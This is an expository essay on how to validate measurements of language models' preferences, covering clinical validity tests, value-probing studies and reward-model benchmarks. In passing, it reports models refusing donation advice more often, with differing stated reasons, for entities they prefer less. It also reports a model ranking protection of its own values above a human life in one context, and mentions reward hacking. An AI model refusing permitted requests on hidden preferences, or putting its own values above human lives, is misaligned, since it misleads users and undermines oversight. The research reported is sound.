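Psychologists have long called this method symptom validity testing. *Differentiating Factitious from Malingered Symptomatology* uses that term only for checks on the symptoms people report, and uses "performance validity tests" for checks on their test performance.

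A score near half doesn't prove that the person is honest. Orthey and colleagues note that many feigners deliberately answer at random, and the test misses them. Others give too few wrong answers to score clearly below chance. With 50 questions, someone guessing will get 16 or fewer right less than 1% of the time, so 16 is a reasonable cut-off. But a person who knows every answer and gives the wrong one 60% of the time will score that low only about 16% of the time. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that scores below chance are rare even among people who feign, so clinicians combine several tests.

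*Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* puts the rate of feigning in court cases at 10 to 30%. If 20% of the people a clinic examines are feigning, and the test catches 16% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest people, then 80% of those it flags are feigning. But 17.5% of those who pass are feigning too, only slightly below the 20% in the whole group. Clinicians' own judgement may be no better. In one experiment the paper describes, clinicians who knew there were actors among their patients identified half the actors but also wrongly suspected 57% of the genuine patients.

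Cacioli tried to apply the method to small language models and did not find the below-chance scores it relies on.

A preference test has no correct answer to avoid, so a low score is easier to interpret than in the clinical test. If a model picks the owl in only 10% of counterbalanced comparisons with the dolphin, it favours the dolphin. As in the clinical test, though, extreme scores are more informative than middling ones. A share far from 50% shows that the content of the options affects the choice, while a share near 50% could mean indifference, random answering or a position lock.

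### The missing reference standard

If we test an ordinary chat model for a preference for owls, we have no separate way to establish whether it has that preference. When a clinical test has no reference standard, the FDA recommends constructing one independently of the new test, ideally before collecting any data.

Under our working definition, a preference has to persist across wordings, orders and occasions. We could therefore question each model in hundreds of wordings, several languages and several system prompts, having decided in advance how consistent its answers must be to count as a preference. We could then check whether a quick ten-question test identifies the same models. The long test should not include those ten questions, because shared questions would tend to make the two tests agree. The comparison would show how well the quick test approximates the long one, but not whether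 either predicts what a model does outside the test.

Without a reference standard, researchers can only report how often two tests agree. The FDA advises against calling these rates "sensitivity" and "specificity", because two tests can agree and both be wrong. A new test may also agree poorly with an old one because the new test is better.

Overall agreement can be especially misleading when few results are positive. Suppose a free-answer test flags ten models out of 1,000 as owl-lovers, and a forced-choice test flags 40, including nine of those ten. The tests agree on 96.8% of models, and the forced-choice test flags 90% of the models flagged by the free-answer test. But only 22.5% of the models flagged by the forced-choice test are also flagged by the free-answer test.

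Adding more tests doesn't remove the problem. Statisticians can estimate each test's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among several tests, treating the true condition as an unobserved variable. But the FDA warns that different statistical models of this kind can fit the data equally well and give very different estimates. These methods would be hard to apply to preference tests, because two forced-choice tests may share a position bias and make the same mistakes.

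### What trained models can supply

Training can provide a partial reference standard. If researchers train a model to favour owls, as in the subliminal-learning experiments, they have a reason independent of the preference test to classify it as preferring owls. With enough of these models, and others trained similarly but not to favour owls, they can estimate a test's sensitivity and specificity and choose a cut-off.

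The sample size here is the number of models. Ten thousand answers from one model measure that model precisely, but they still count as one case, just as 10,000 blood samples from one patient would. If a test detects the preference in nine out of ten trained models, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 98%.

Training a model to favour owls doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose researchers train 100 models and only 80 acquire the preference. If the test is positive for 90% of those 80 and for 10% of the other 20, it will flag 74 models. Researchers who assume that all 100 acquired the preference will then calculate a sensitivity of 74%, when it is really 90%. They can't correct this by using the same test to exclude models on which the training failed, because they would also exclude models that have the preference but that the test missed. The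 comparison models can be misclassified too, since some may favour owls without being trained to.

Psychologists have a similar difficulty when they validate tests for feigning. *Development of Cut Scores for Feigning Spectrum Behavior* describes two solutions. In a simulation study, researchers ask healthy people to fake a condition and compare them with real patients. In a known-groups study, they first sort people by another measure or a known diagnosis. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2016) evaluated a forced-choice memory test on both kinds of feigner in *Assessment of feigned cognitive impairment in severe traumatic brain injury patients*. Forty healthy volunteers feigned impairment on instruction, and 30 brain-injury patients had given invalid performances without being told to. Both groups scored much lower than honest participants.

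Models with a trained preference resemble the volunteers. For a known-groups study, we would also need models that acquired a preference by accident, and a way to identify them without the test we want to validate. In people, the two designs have produced similar results for at least one widely used questionnaire. That is encouraging, but it isn't evidence about models. A model that learned to praise owls from thousands of explicit examples may be much easier to detect than one whose preference is a side effect of other training.

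Spectrum bias is a serious risk. If every trained model names owls in 60% of its answers and every comparison model in 10%, almost any test will have a sensitivity and specificity near 100%. Researchers can reduce the risk by training models to several strengths of preference and reporting the sensitivity at each strength.

A validation study also needs a rule for counting refusals. Suppose 100 models have the preference, and the test is positive for 60 and negative for 10, while the other 30 refuse to answer. If we discard the refusals, the sensitivity is 60/70, or 86%. The FDA suggests counting unclear results first as positive and then as negative, which gives a sensitivity between 60% and 90%.

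QUADAS-3, the current tool for judging studies of medical tests, has reviewers describe an ideal trial before they assess the real ones. It checks for bias in four areas: the participants, the test, the target condition and the analysis. For an owl test, the participants in an ideal trial would be many models from several developers, with preferences of different strengths. The testers would not know how each model had been trained, and they would use the system prompt and settings of the product the test is for. Researchers would choose the cut-off and decide how to treat refusals in advance.

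Such a trial would show how well the test detects trained preferences of a given kind, but not how likely a positive result is to be correct for an ordinary model. That depends on how common the preference is among ordinary models, and in the trial the researchers chose how many models would have it. If 1% of ordinary models had the preference, a test with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.1% for even half of its positive results to be correct. The same arithmetic applies when an auditor checks a single model for 1,000 possible preferences and expects it to have ten.

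## Do the scores agree with each other and with what the model does?

Researchers can't look up an ordinary model's true preferences, but they can check a score in two ways. They can measure the same items with another method and compare the results, or they can test whether the score predicts what the model does later in a different task. A score can pass one check and fail the other. For example, two questionnaires may agree closely on who likes running, but neither may predict who goes running when it rains.

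### Ratings, choices and free answers

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on the same 5,144 situations. These came from four existing collections, which cover everyday dilemmas, short moral choices, conflicts about the use of AI, and longer social situations. Each situation has two prepared responses, or five in the collection of social situations. The researchers tested 35 configurations, each a model with its prompt format and settings. Twenty used chat or instruction-following models, and 15 used base models, which only continue a text.

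Each configuration rated every prepared response separately, using one of six phrases expressing different degrees of endorsement. It also chose between pairs of responses, with each pair shown in both orders, and wrote its own short answer without seeing the prepared ones. It gave one answer per prompt, at temperature zero.

The three methods can disagree completely about a single situation. In one case, the open model GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. When it chose between the five responses in pairs, it preferred a different one in all eight of that response's comparisons (against four alternatives, each in two orders). GLM-4.7's own answer was mainly about legal options, safety and regaining control.

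To test whether ratings generally predict choices, Chetvergov and colleagues gave each pair 1 point if the model chose the response it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the lower-rated one, and half a point if the ratings were tied. Random choices would average 0.5. In the 17 configurations with enough usable answers, the median score was about 0.73, and all 17 scored above 0.5 in each of the four collections. Ties pull the average towards 0.5, and they may be common because there are only six possible ratings. If a third of the pairs were tied, an average of 0.73 would mean the model chose the higher-rated response in 84% of the untied pairs.

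Ten of the 17 configurations also met stricter criteria set in advance, such as at least 80% valid answers in every collection. All ten follow instructions. The other seven also had positive results in every collection, so they must have failed because they gave too few valid answers or the result was too uncertain, not because their choices contradicted their ratings. The remaining 18 configurations gave too few usable answers to calculate the effect, a problem that mainly affects base models.

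The researchers then compared the values behind the answers. A scoring program linked each response to psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, benevolence and power. This gave three rankings of the values for each model, one each from its ratings, choices and free answers. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.43 between ratings and free answers, and 0.50 between choices and free answers. With only ten values, a correlation has to be about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so 0.43 or 0.50 is weak evidence of agreement in any one model.

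The 0.73 may also be inflated, because ratings and choices both use the same prepared responses. If security appears in many of those responses, it can rank high by both methods even when a model rates and chooses at random. Free answers are new text, so their agreement with ratings or choices isn't inflated in this way.

One of the study's tests partly addresses this. It compares the values in a model's free answer with those in the responses the model endorsed, first for the same situation and then for a random other one. The match was better for the same situation in all 18 configurations that allowed the comparison, but only by a median of 0.07 on a scale where identical profiles score 1. The topic could explain even this small difference, since almost any sensible answer about a burglary will mention security. Comparing one model's free answer with another model's endorsements for the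 same situation would show how much of the match is specific to the model.

A standard 40-item values questionnaire agreed even less with the free answers. Across 14 configurations, the correlation was about 0.04.

### How well can a program read values in text?

None of the correlations between value profiles met the study's criteria. The main scoring program found no values in 47% of the free answers, so no configuration had enough scored text in all four collections. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore treat the three correlations as exploratory and don't count the missing scores as evidence that the methods disagree.

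Other programs scored the same answers differently. FULCRA found several values in 96% of the answers, but the typical gap between its two highest scores was only 0.00024, which makes the top value nearly arbitrary. To check the programs, three people labelled the values in 200 free answers. FULCRA agreed best with the majority's labels, with an AUC of 0.89, but only on the 91 answers for which the researchers had matching output. Another program reached 0.78 on all 200.

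The people agreed only moderately with one another, with a kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A free-text score therefore includes a judgement about what the text expresses, and careful readers often disagree about that. Comparing ratings with choices avoids this problem because it needs no scoring program.

### Preferring one's own answer

Another test paired each model's free answer with the prepared responses, again in both orders. A comparison scored 1 if the model chose its own answer both times, −1 if it chose the prepared response both times, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. All 17 configurations that met the criteria favoured their own answers, with averages from 0.51 to 0.93 and a median of 0.79. A model would average 0.79, for example, if it chose its own answer both times in 85% of comparisons and the prepared response both times in 6%.

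This is the study's largest effect, but it may have little to do with values. The model's own answer may be more detailed or better suited to the situation than a short prepared response. Davidson and colleagues found that models picked the answer they rated best, whoever had written it. To separate authorship from quality, researchers could also have each model compare the prepared responses with another model's free answer.

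The order of the options affected the choices in all 18 configurations with enough data. Ten favoured the first option and eight the second, and the largest departure from an even split was 16 percentage points.

### Three ways to score one survey question

Researchers can get different results even from a single multiple-choice question. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared three scores on 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. The scores were the probability of each option's letter, the probability of the whole option averaged over its tokens, and the option's share of ten sampled answers. They tested open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, then changed the style of the prompt, the order of the labels, and the labels themselves, none of which should affect a model's values.

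All three scores changed considerably, though less in larger models. The choice of token could matter as much as the choice of method, because many models treat "A" and "A" with a space before it as different tokens. Reading the wrong one could change the top answer on more than half of the questions.

The whole-option score was the most stable, but part of that stability may come from how it is calculated. It uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Once a model has written the letter "A", it only has to copy the rest of the option from the prompt, so the remaining tokens have probabilities close to one. If two options are each four tokens long, including the letter, and their letters have probabilities of 81% and 1%, the geometric means are about 0.95 and 0.32. The ratio between the options shrinks from 81 to one to three to one. Scores that are closer together change less when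 the prompt changes, regardless of what the model prefers.

This flattening doesn't affect which option ranks first when the options are the same length. Judged by which option ranks first, the whole-option score was more stable in only some of the models. Shen and colleagues point out that a method that gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but meaningless.

They also tested whether the survey answers match judgements about concrete actions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote short scenarios for each survey question. In one, a character's spouse suggests taking in their elderly parents, and the character either prepares a room or looks for an assisted living facility. The models rated how much they favoured each action. These ratings mostly correlated with the survey answers at only 0.1 to 0.3, though some Qwen models reached about 0.4.

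The models only rated what a fictional character might do, so the weak correlations don't show that the models act against their values. The scenarios also depend on GPT-4 Turbo's idea of which action expresses a value. Someone who cares deeply about family may still think the parents would be better off in assisted living.

### Short and long answers

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2026) compared models' short-answer choices with their longer writing. They gave 1,360 everyday dilemmas to five families of small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For the short answers, the models chose between two actions, each associated with several values, such as honesty and courage for one and privacy for the other. Nair and Wang treated each action's values as a team and estimated the strength of each value with TrueSkill, a rating method from online games.

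For the long answers, the models had to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that expressed the values they preferred most. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it first appeared. The resulting preferences correlated only weakly with those from the short answers, though training the models to act as assistants modestly improved the agreement. Preferences from 10 and 20 arguments agreed with each other more than either did with preferences from five.

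An argument's position in an answer is a questionable measure of preference. Nair and Wang average a value's position only over the answers that mention it, so a value that appears in just two answers, first both times, ranks above one that appears second in a thousand answers.

Some of the disagreement also comes from noise. The olmo-7b model gave inconsistent value orders even when it answered the same long-form prompts again, so its long answers could hardly agree well with anything else. Psychologists describe this limit with a formula:

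observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second).

Reliability here is the correlation between two independent runs of the same test. If the short answers have a reliability of 0.8 and the long answers 0.3, even a perfect underlying match will produce a correlation of only about 0.49. A weak correlation between two methods is therefore hard to interpret until we know each method's reliability.

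### From preferences to advice

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) tested whether scores agree with each other and with what the model does. They asked five unnamed frontier models which of two entities they preferred, for every pair of 72 entities to which a user might donate, and calculated Elo ratings from the answers. Each model also ranked 36 of the entities directly. The Elo order and the direct ranking correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 in all five models, far higher than the correlations between ratings and free answers in *STONIC*.

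The comparison isn't quite fair to *STONIC*, because both of Slama's methods use the same question about the same named entities, and neither needs a program to find a preference in a paragraph of text. But the result shows that the order doesn't depend on asking about two items at a time. The models could also rank the entities alphabetically almost without error, and the alphabetical order was unrelated to their preferences.

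The researchers then tested the models' behaviour in separate conversations. When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the models' advice closely followed their preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations between the amounts and their preferences were 0.80 to 0.91.

Advice of this kind affects users directly, but it is also very close to the original question. The pairwise prompt described the decision as subjective to discourage refusals, and Slama and colleagues acknowledge that this may have encouraged the model to use its own preferences. A different request can weaken the link. In Jee and Shaw's study, a model's film recommendations for a general audience correlated at only about 0.3 with its own stated preferences.

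Refusals are further removed from the question used to measure preferences. The researchers asked for donation advice again, this time without the techniques that had prevented refusals, and counted how many attempts it took to get an answer. All five models refused more often when less preferred entities were involved, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. The stated reasons also varied with preference. Three of the models cited neutrality in 27 to 30% of refusals for the least preferred quarter of the entities, but in only 1 to 2% for the most preferred quarter, where they nearly always said that the decision was a personal one. A user could not tell that the model's preferences had affected whether it answered or what reason it gave.

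### From preferences to performance

The evidence is much weaker for task performance. Slama and colleagues told the models that a user was in a competition and would donate the winnings to a named entity. The models then answered yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ benchmark. Two models were more accurate when a preferred entity stood to benefit, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64 between preference and accuracy. One showed signs of the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship.

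The accuracy of one of the two models rose only from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred. The correlation can still be high because it measures how consistently two things change together, not how much they change. With 9,427 questions for every entity, the researchers could detect a consistent difference that no user would notice.

The researchers found no effect on two sets of longer tasks, 53 general assistant tasks and 16 cybersecurity challenges, in which the models used tools such as web search and a command line. Each model attempted every task five times for each of its five most preferred and five least preferred entities. This gave 1,325 general runs and 400 cybersecurity runs for the most preferred entities, and the same numbers for the least preferred. If all the runs varied independently, the study could reliably detect differences of about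 4 to 5 percentage points on the general tasks and 8 to 10 on the cybersecurity challenges. It would have missed an effect as small as the one on BoolQ, and the researchers advise caution in interpreting these null results.

### Does a preferred outcome improve the work?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) designed a more direct test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first had seven models choose between outcomes in four areas: saving people of various religions, saving people of various countries, saving animals, and enacting policies. They then fitted a Thurstone model to each model's choices in each area. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94% of the choices left out of the fit, with a range of 89% to 100%.

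Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version used an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking, and the other used one from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two resulting texts in both orders without seeing the promised outcomes.

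After 8,400 such comparisons, the texts written for preferred outcomes had won 51.2% of those that didn't end in a tie. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage. Other changes to the prompt did affect the judges' verdicts:

| Difference between the two prompts | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More preferred outcome, against a less preferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
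| Plea to do well, against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The plea improved the work significantly in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the judges could detect better writing and the models could produce it. It also added about 66 words to the average report on a technical failure, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two.

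A pairwise scale normally has no natural zero, so an outcome from the bottom third of a ranking, such as saving a few people, may still be positive for the model. If every outcome were a good incentive, essays written for low-ranked outcomes could be as good as those written for high-ranked ones. Zhou and Ackerman checked for this by comparing preferred outcomes with a prompt that promised nothing, and preferred outcomes still gave no advantage. Larger differences in utility didn't help either, nor did letting the models reason before writing.

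The harmful outcomes are an exception. They made the work worse, so a promised outcome can affect the quality of a text. But the researchers chose them as causes that training had probably taught models to avoid, not from the fitted rankings. The effect may therefore come from a learned reluctance to help with harm, which is different from working harder for something the model prefers.

The experiment is limited because the sponsor was imaginary and Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models. The interval also allows for a small benefit, up to about 3.6 points above an even split.

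### Why are choices easier to predict than effort?

In Thurstone's model, choices depend only on the noise and on the differences between the outcomes' utilities. We could write the quality of a text produced for outcome *i*, whose utility is *u*ᵢ, as

quality = *b* + λ*u*ᵢ + noise,

where *b* is the quality the model would produce anyway and λ is how strongly the outcome's utility affects its work. λ has no effect on the choices. A model with λ equal to zero could therefore make perfectly predictable choices and write equally well for every outcome.

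The table gives a rough idea of how small λ must be. If the noise follows a bell curve, winning 76.8% of comparisons means the plea raised quality by about 0.73 standard deviations of the noise in a comparison. The 51.2% for preferred outcomes corresponds to 0.03. Even the top of its interval, 53.6%, corresponds to 0.09, about an eighth of the plea's effect.

The format of the test also makes choices easier to predict. When a model chooses between two outcomes, a slight tendency can decide its answer because hardly anything else affects it. When it writes an essay, the promised outcome competes with everything else that affects the text, including the topic, the instructions and the training to be helpful. Slama and colleagues suggest that this training may push models to do well whoever benefits. They also suggest that the preferences may be associations learned from text, which can put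 items in a consistent order but don't work as goals.

The choices left out of a fit also have the same format as the choices used to make it, so any rule the model follows in one set will help predict the other, even a simple one such as picking the larger number. Many of Zhou and Ackerman's outcomes combine a group with a number, such as 60 giant pandas, so a general preference for saving more lives would make many choices predictable. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fit also predicted 92% of choices about the policies, which have no such numbers.

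High accuracy on held-out choices shows that a model's choices are coherent, as Mazeika and colleagues found in *Utility Engineering*, but the model may still not work towards the outcomes it ranks highly.

### The same choice in a Reddit post

Most of these tests ask a bare question, while users usually give a model a larger task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put the same choices into five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog script, and a neutral prompt that contained only the question. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens within the context before choosing. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

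The first experiment compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. For every model and trait, the researchers tested whether two contexts gave different choices. The choices differed significantly in 37% of 300 tests, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The researchers then varied the wording and the temperature for one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B. For that model, changing the context produced significant differences in 37% of tests, changing the wording in 10%, and changing the temperature in 5%, which is no more than chance.

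The changes also followed the same pattern in all five models. Each model ranked richer Western-aligned countries higher under the neutral prompt, and poorer countries higher in the video script, than it did on average over all contexts. The neutral prompt is therefore one context among several, and its results may differ systematically from what users see.

The second experiment estimated utilities for 50 outcomes, including saved lives, sums of money and changes to an AI system. The overall order was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But an average of 60.8% of the outcomes across the five models changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Both results can be true because easy comparisons, such as nuclear war versus a cure for Alzheimer's disease, keep the correlation high while neighbouring outcomes swap ranks.

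Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. This overstates the typical change because it compares the two most extreme of five noisy estimates. The average change between two contexts was 1.55-fold. Exchange rates also become unstable when an outcome's utility is close to zero, which probably explains why 5% of the pairs changed more than 155-fold in one model.

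Some changes concern the comparisons safety researchers care about most. When the context was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when the context was a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

The experiment doesn't show why the context matters. A model may apply different values in a Reddit post, or it may keep the same values and write what it predicts a Reddit user would want. The result is the same for someone reading the post. A developer who wants to predict what a model will write on Reddit should measure its choices in that context.

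### When people choose one bet and price another higher

Psychologists have argued for half a century about similar disagreements between measures of people's preferences. O'Donoghue and colleagues trace the debate to experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971. Participants chose between two bets, one with a high chance of a moderate prize and one with a low chance of a large prize, then separately stated what each bet was worth to them.

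Suppose the first bet gives a 90% chance of winning $10 and the second a 10% chance of winning $90. Someone may choose the first bet but value it at $8 and the second at $12. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. People often choose the safer bet and put a higher price on the riskier one, but they do the opposite much less often.

If people had a fixed preference and made the same random errors with both methods, the two kinds of reversal should be about equally common. Many psychologists therefore concluded that people construct a preference when asked, rather than report one they already have, and that the question affects the result.

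O'Donoghue and colleagues found that different amounts of noise in choosing and pricing can explain many of these results, but probably not all of them. The direction of the remaining differences depended on the bets. When people compared a sure amount with a bet, they were more cautious in choosing than in pricing if the bet had two possible results, and more cautious in pricing if it had three. There was no consistent difference when they compared two bets.

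### No stable preference, or one preference with different errors?

The same two explanations could apply to language models. A model may construct an answer to each question, with no underlying preference for the scores to measure. Or it may have a single preference that ratings, choices and essays measure with different errors.

The second explanation is easier to test in language models than in people. O'Donoghue's model requires both methods to favour the same option more than half the time. Experimenters rarely get enough answers from one person to check this, so they pool answers from many people. A language model can answer the same question hundreds of times in fresh conversations. If it chooses response A over B in 70% of counterbalanced comparisons but rates B higher than A in 70% of separate ratings, symmetric noise around one preference can't explain the disagreement.

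*STONIC* has cases that look like this, such as GLM-4.7's, but it has only one answer per prompt, at a temperature of zero, so we can't tell how firm each answer was. The test also assumes that the model has only one ordering. If Chawla and colleagues are right that some models mix several orderings, one model may behave like a group of people with different preferences, and its averages could disagree for the same reasons a group's do.

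Noise is a plausible explanation for the weak correlations with free text. If a model's ratings had a reliability of 0.9 and its program-scored free answers had a reliability of only 0.25, the observed correlation of 0.43 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.9. If the free answers had a reliability of 0.8, the true correlation would be only about 0.5. Researchers could estimate the reliability by splitting the situations into random halves and comparing the two resulting profiles. But this estimate could be too high, because a program that wrongly finds benevolence everywhere would do so in both halves.

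Random noise can't explain the effects of context. In Trhlik's experiment, the rankings of countries shifted in the same direction in all five models, and repeated sampling at other temperatures produced no comparable shifts. To say that each model has one preference and each context adds its own bias, we would need to know which context shows the preference without bias, and we have no special reason to assume that the neutral prompt does.

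The working definition counts something as a preference only if it persists when the question changes. The broad order of Trhlik's outcomes persists, but many of the finer differences don't, including some between human lives in different regions. An exchange rate between those lives therefore describes a model only in the context where researchers measured it.

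## Which score shows that a reward model or AI judge will be useful?

Developers use a reward model's preferences to select another model's answers or to train that model, so they can check whether a preference score predicts the results. In best-of-*N* selection, a language model writes *N* answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, and training makes those that score above average more likely. Developers also use AI judges instead of human raters to compare models.

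### Equal accuracy, different winners

Most tests of reward models report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the better answer the higher score. This is a forced-choice score in which human raters or an answer key determine the right choice. Best-of-N selection is a top-1 task, because it keeps only the highest-scoring answer.

A third measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), scores a whole ranking but gives the most weight to the top. If the item in place *k* has quality *q*ₖ, the ranking's total is

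DCG = the sum over all places of (2^*q*ₖ − 1) / log₂(*k* + 1).

NDCG divides this total by the total for the correct order, so a perfect ranking gets 1.

Suppose people rate five answers, A to E, at 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and two reward models rank them as follows.

| | Ranking | Pairwise accuracy | Answer selected | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | A, B, E, D, C | 70% | A, the best | 0.98 |
| Model 2 | D, A, B, C, E | 70% | D, the second worst | 0.71 |

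Each model gets three of the ten pairs wrong. Model 1 puts the three worst answers in the wrong order, which doesn't matter in best-of-five selection. Model 2's errors all come from overrating D, but D is the answer the user will see.

For these five answers, an NDCG of 0.71 is slightly below the chance average. A random order would average 0.72, and the exact reverse of the correct order would get 0.51. Unlike a correlation, NDCG isn't zero when two rankings are unrelated, so we need to know the chance level to interpret it.

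### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) resembles best-of-N selection more closely than pairwise comparisons do. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. In the first five areas, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to give the right one the highest score, so random scores would succeed 25% of the time.

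On average, reward models score about 20 points lower on this test than on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs. Part of the drop comes from having more options. Under Luce's rule, if the wrong answers are equally tempting, a model that picks the right answer in 90% of pairs would pick it from four answers 75% of the time, a drop of 15 points even if the questions are no harder.

The sixth area, Ties, tests how a reward model scores answers to questions with several correct answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a reward model shouldn't score "red" far above "green". The Ties score depends on whether every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, and whether the gap between the correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. If the spread is larger, reinforcement learning could push a language model towards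 always saying "red" more strongly than it discourages wrong answers.

To see whether the benchmark predicts usefulness, Malik and colleagues had a small open model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven other tests, covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. They then let each of 113 reward models pick its favourite from the same 16 answers. The reward models' average benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the answers they picked. (Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's uses only their order.)

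That is strong evidence that the benchmark separates good reward models from bad ones for this use. It's weaker evidence for choosing among the top few, because the 113 models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The average can also be the wrong score to use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, working as a judge, had a lower average than the leading reward model (79.5 against 84.1) but did much better in mathematics (89.8 against 77.6). The mathematics scores predicted results on mathematics and coding tests especially well.

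The benchmark scores predicted much less about the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 different reward models, using a common algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). The weakest reward models produced worse language models, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced similarly good ones.

Some reward models with top scores hardly improved the language model. Their developers had built them from a different starting model. For example, reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct worked badly with Tulu 3 8B, even though the two models descend from the same base model and differ only in their later training. Results were also worse when a reward model had been trained on prompts unlike those used in the reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues conclude that a developer who plans to use PPO should apply the training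 recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the reward model.

They found that other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results well and PPO results poorly. The likely cause is therefore a difference between the two uses rather than a fault in one benchmark's questions.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. Suppose a language model writes a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both have a pairwise accuracy of 100% and would select the good answer in best-of-N. But training changes an answer's probability in proportion to its score's distance from the average, which is 0.5 in both cases. The distance is 0.4 for the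 first reward model and 0.01 for the second, so training with the first shifts the language model towards the good answer 40 times as strongly.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this spread by the reward variance, which is the average squared distance between an answer's score and the mean score, over the answers that the language model is likely to write. In our example, the variances are 0.16 and 0.0001. They prove that when the variance is low, any improvement must take a long time, however accurate the reward model is. The minimum time is proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

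Multiplying every score by 40 would solve the problem in our example, and Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But rescaling doesn't help if a reward model separates gibberish from fluent text by a wide margin and hardly distinguishes one fluent answer from another. Its scores would vary widely overall, but little across the answers that a competent language model writes.

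In their main experiment, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. People's judgements would have been too expensive, so they used the scores of a high-quality reward model, ArmoRM, as the true preferences. They trained five other reward models to imitate ArmoRM, each on a different mixture of the language model's answers and answers from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the six.

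| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the language model's own answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed copy of ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the true score much more slowly than less accurate ones. Across the six reward models, the improvement after one pass through the training prompts had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

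The negative correlations don't mean accuracy is harmful. They come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Accuracy also becomes more important in longer training. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the imitations worked better than training on ArmoRM's own scores, but gains from imitations level off sooner and can reverse. This is reward hacking, in which the language model learns to get high scores for answers that aren't good. In a second experiment with public reward models, scores from the one with the highest variance rose the most during training, but the true score didn't rise to match because that reward model was inaccurate.

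Reward variance may also explain the effect of lineage in *RewardBench 2*. The variance depends on which answers the language model writes, so a reward model can give clearly different scores to one language model's typical answers and nearly equal scores to another's. Razin and colleagues found that the best of four public reward models depended on the language model being trained. A benchmark that ranks reward models without reference to that language model can't account for this.

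### Mistakes that do no harm

Pairwise accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but some have little effect on training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts mistakes by how they affect the true score during reinforcement learning.

A scoring mistake is usually harmless if the answer still scores below the language model's current average, because training makes such answers rarer anyway. It's also harmless if the language model almost never writes that answer. The familiar harmful mistake is giving a bad answer a high score.

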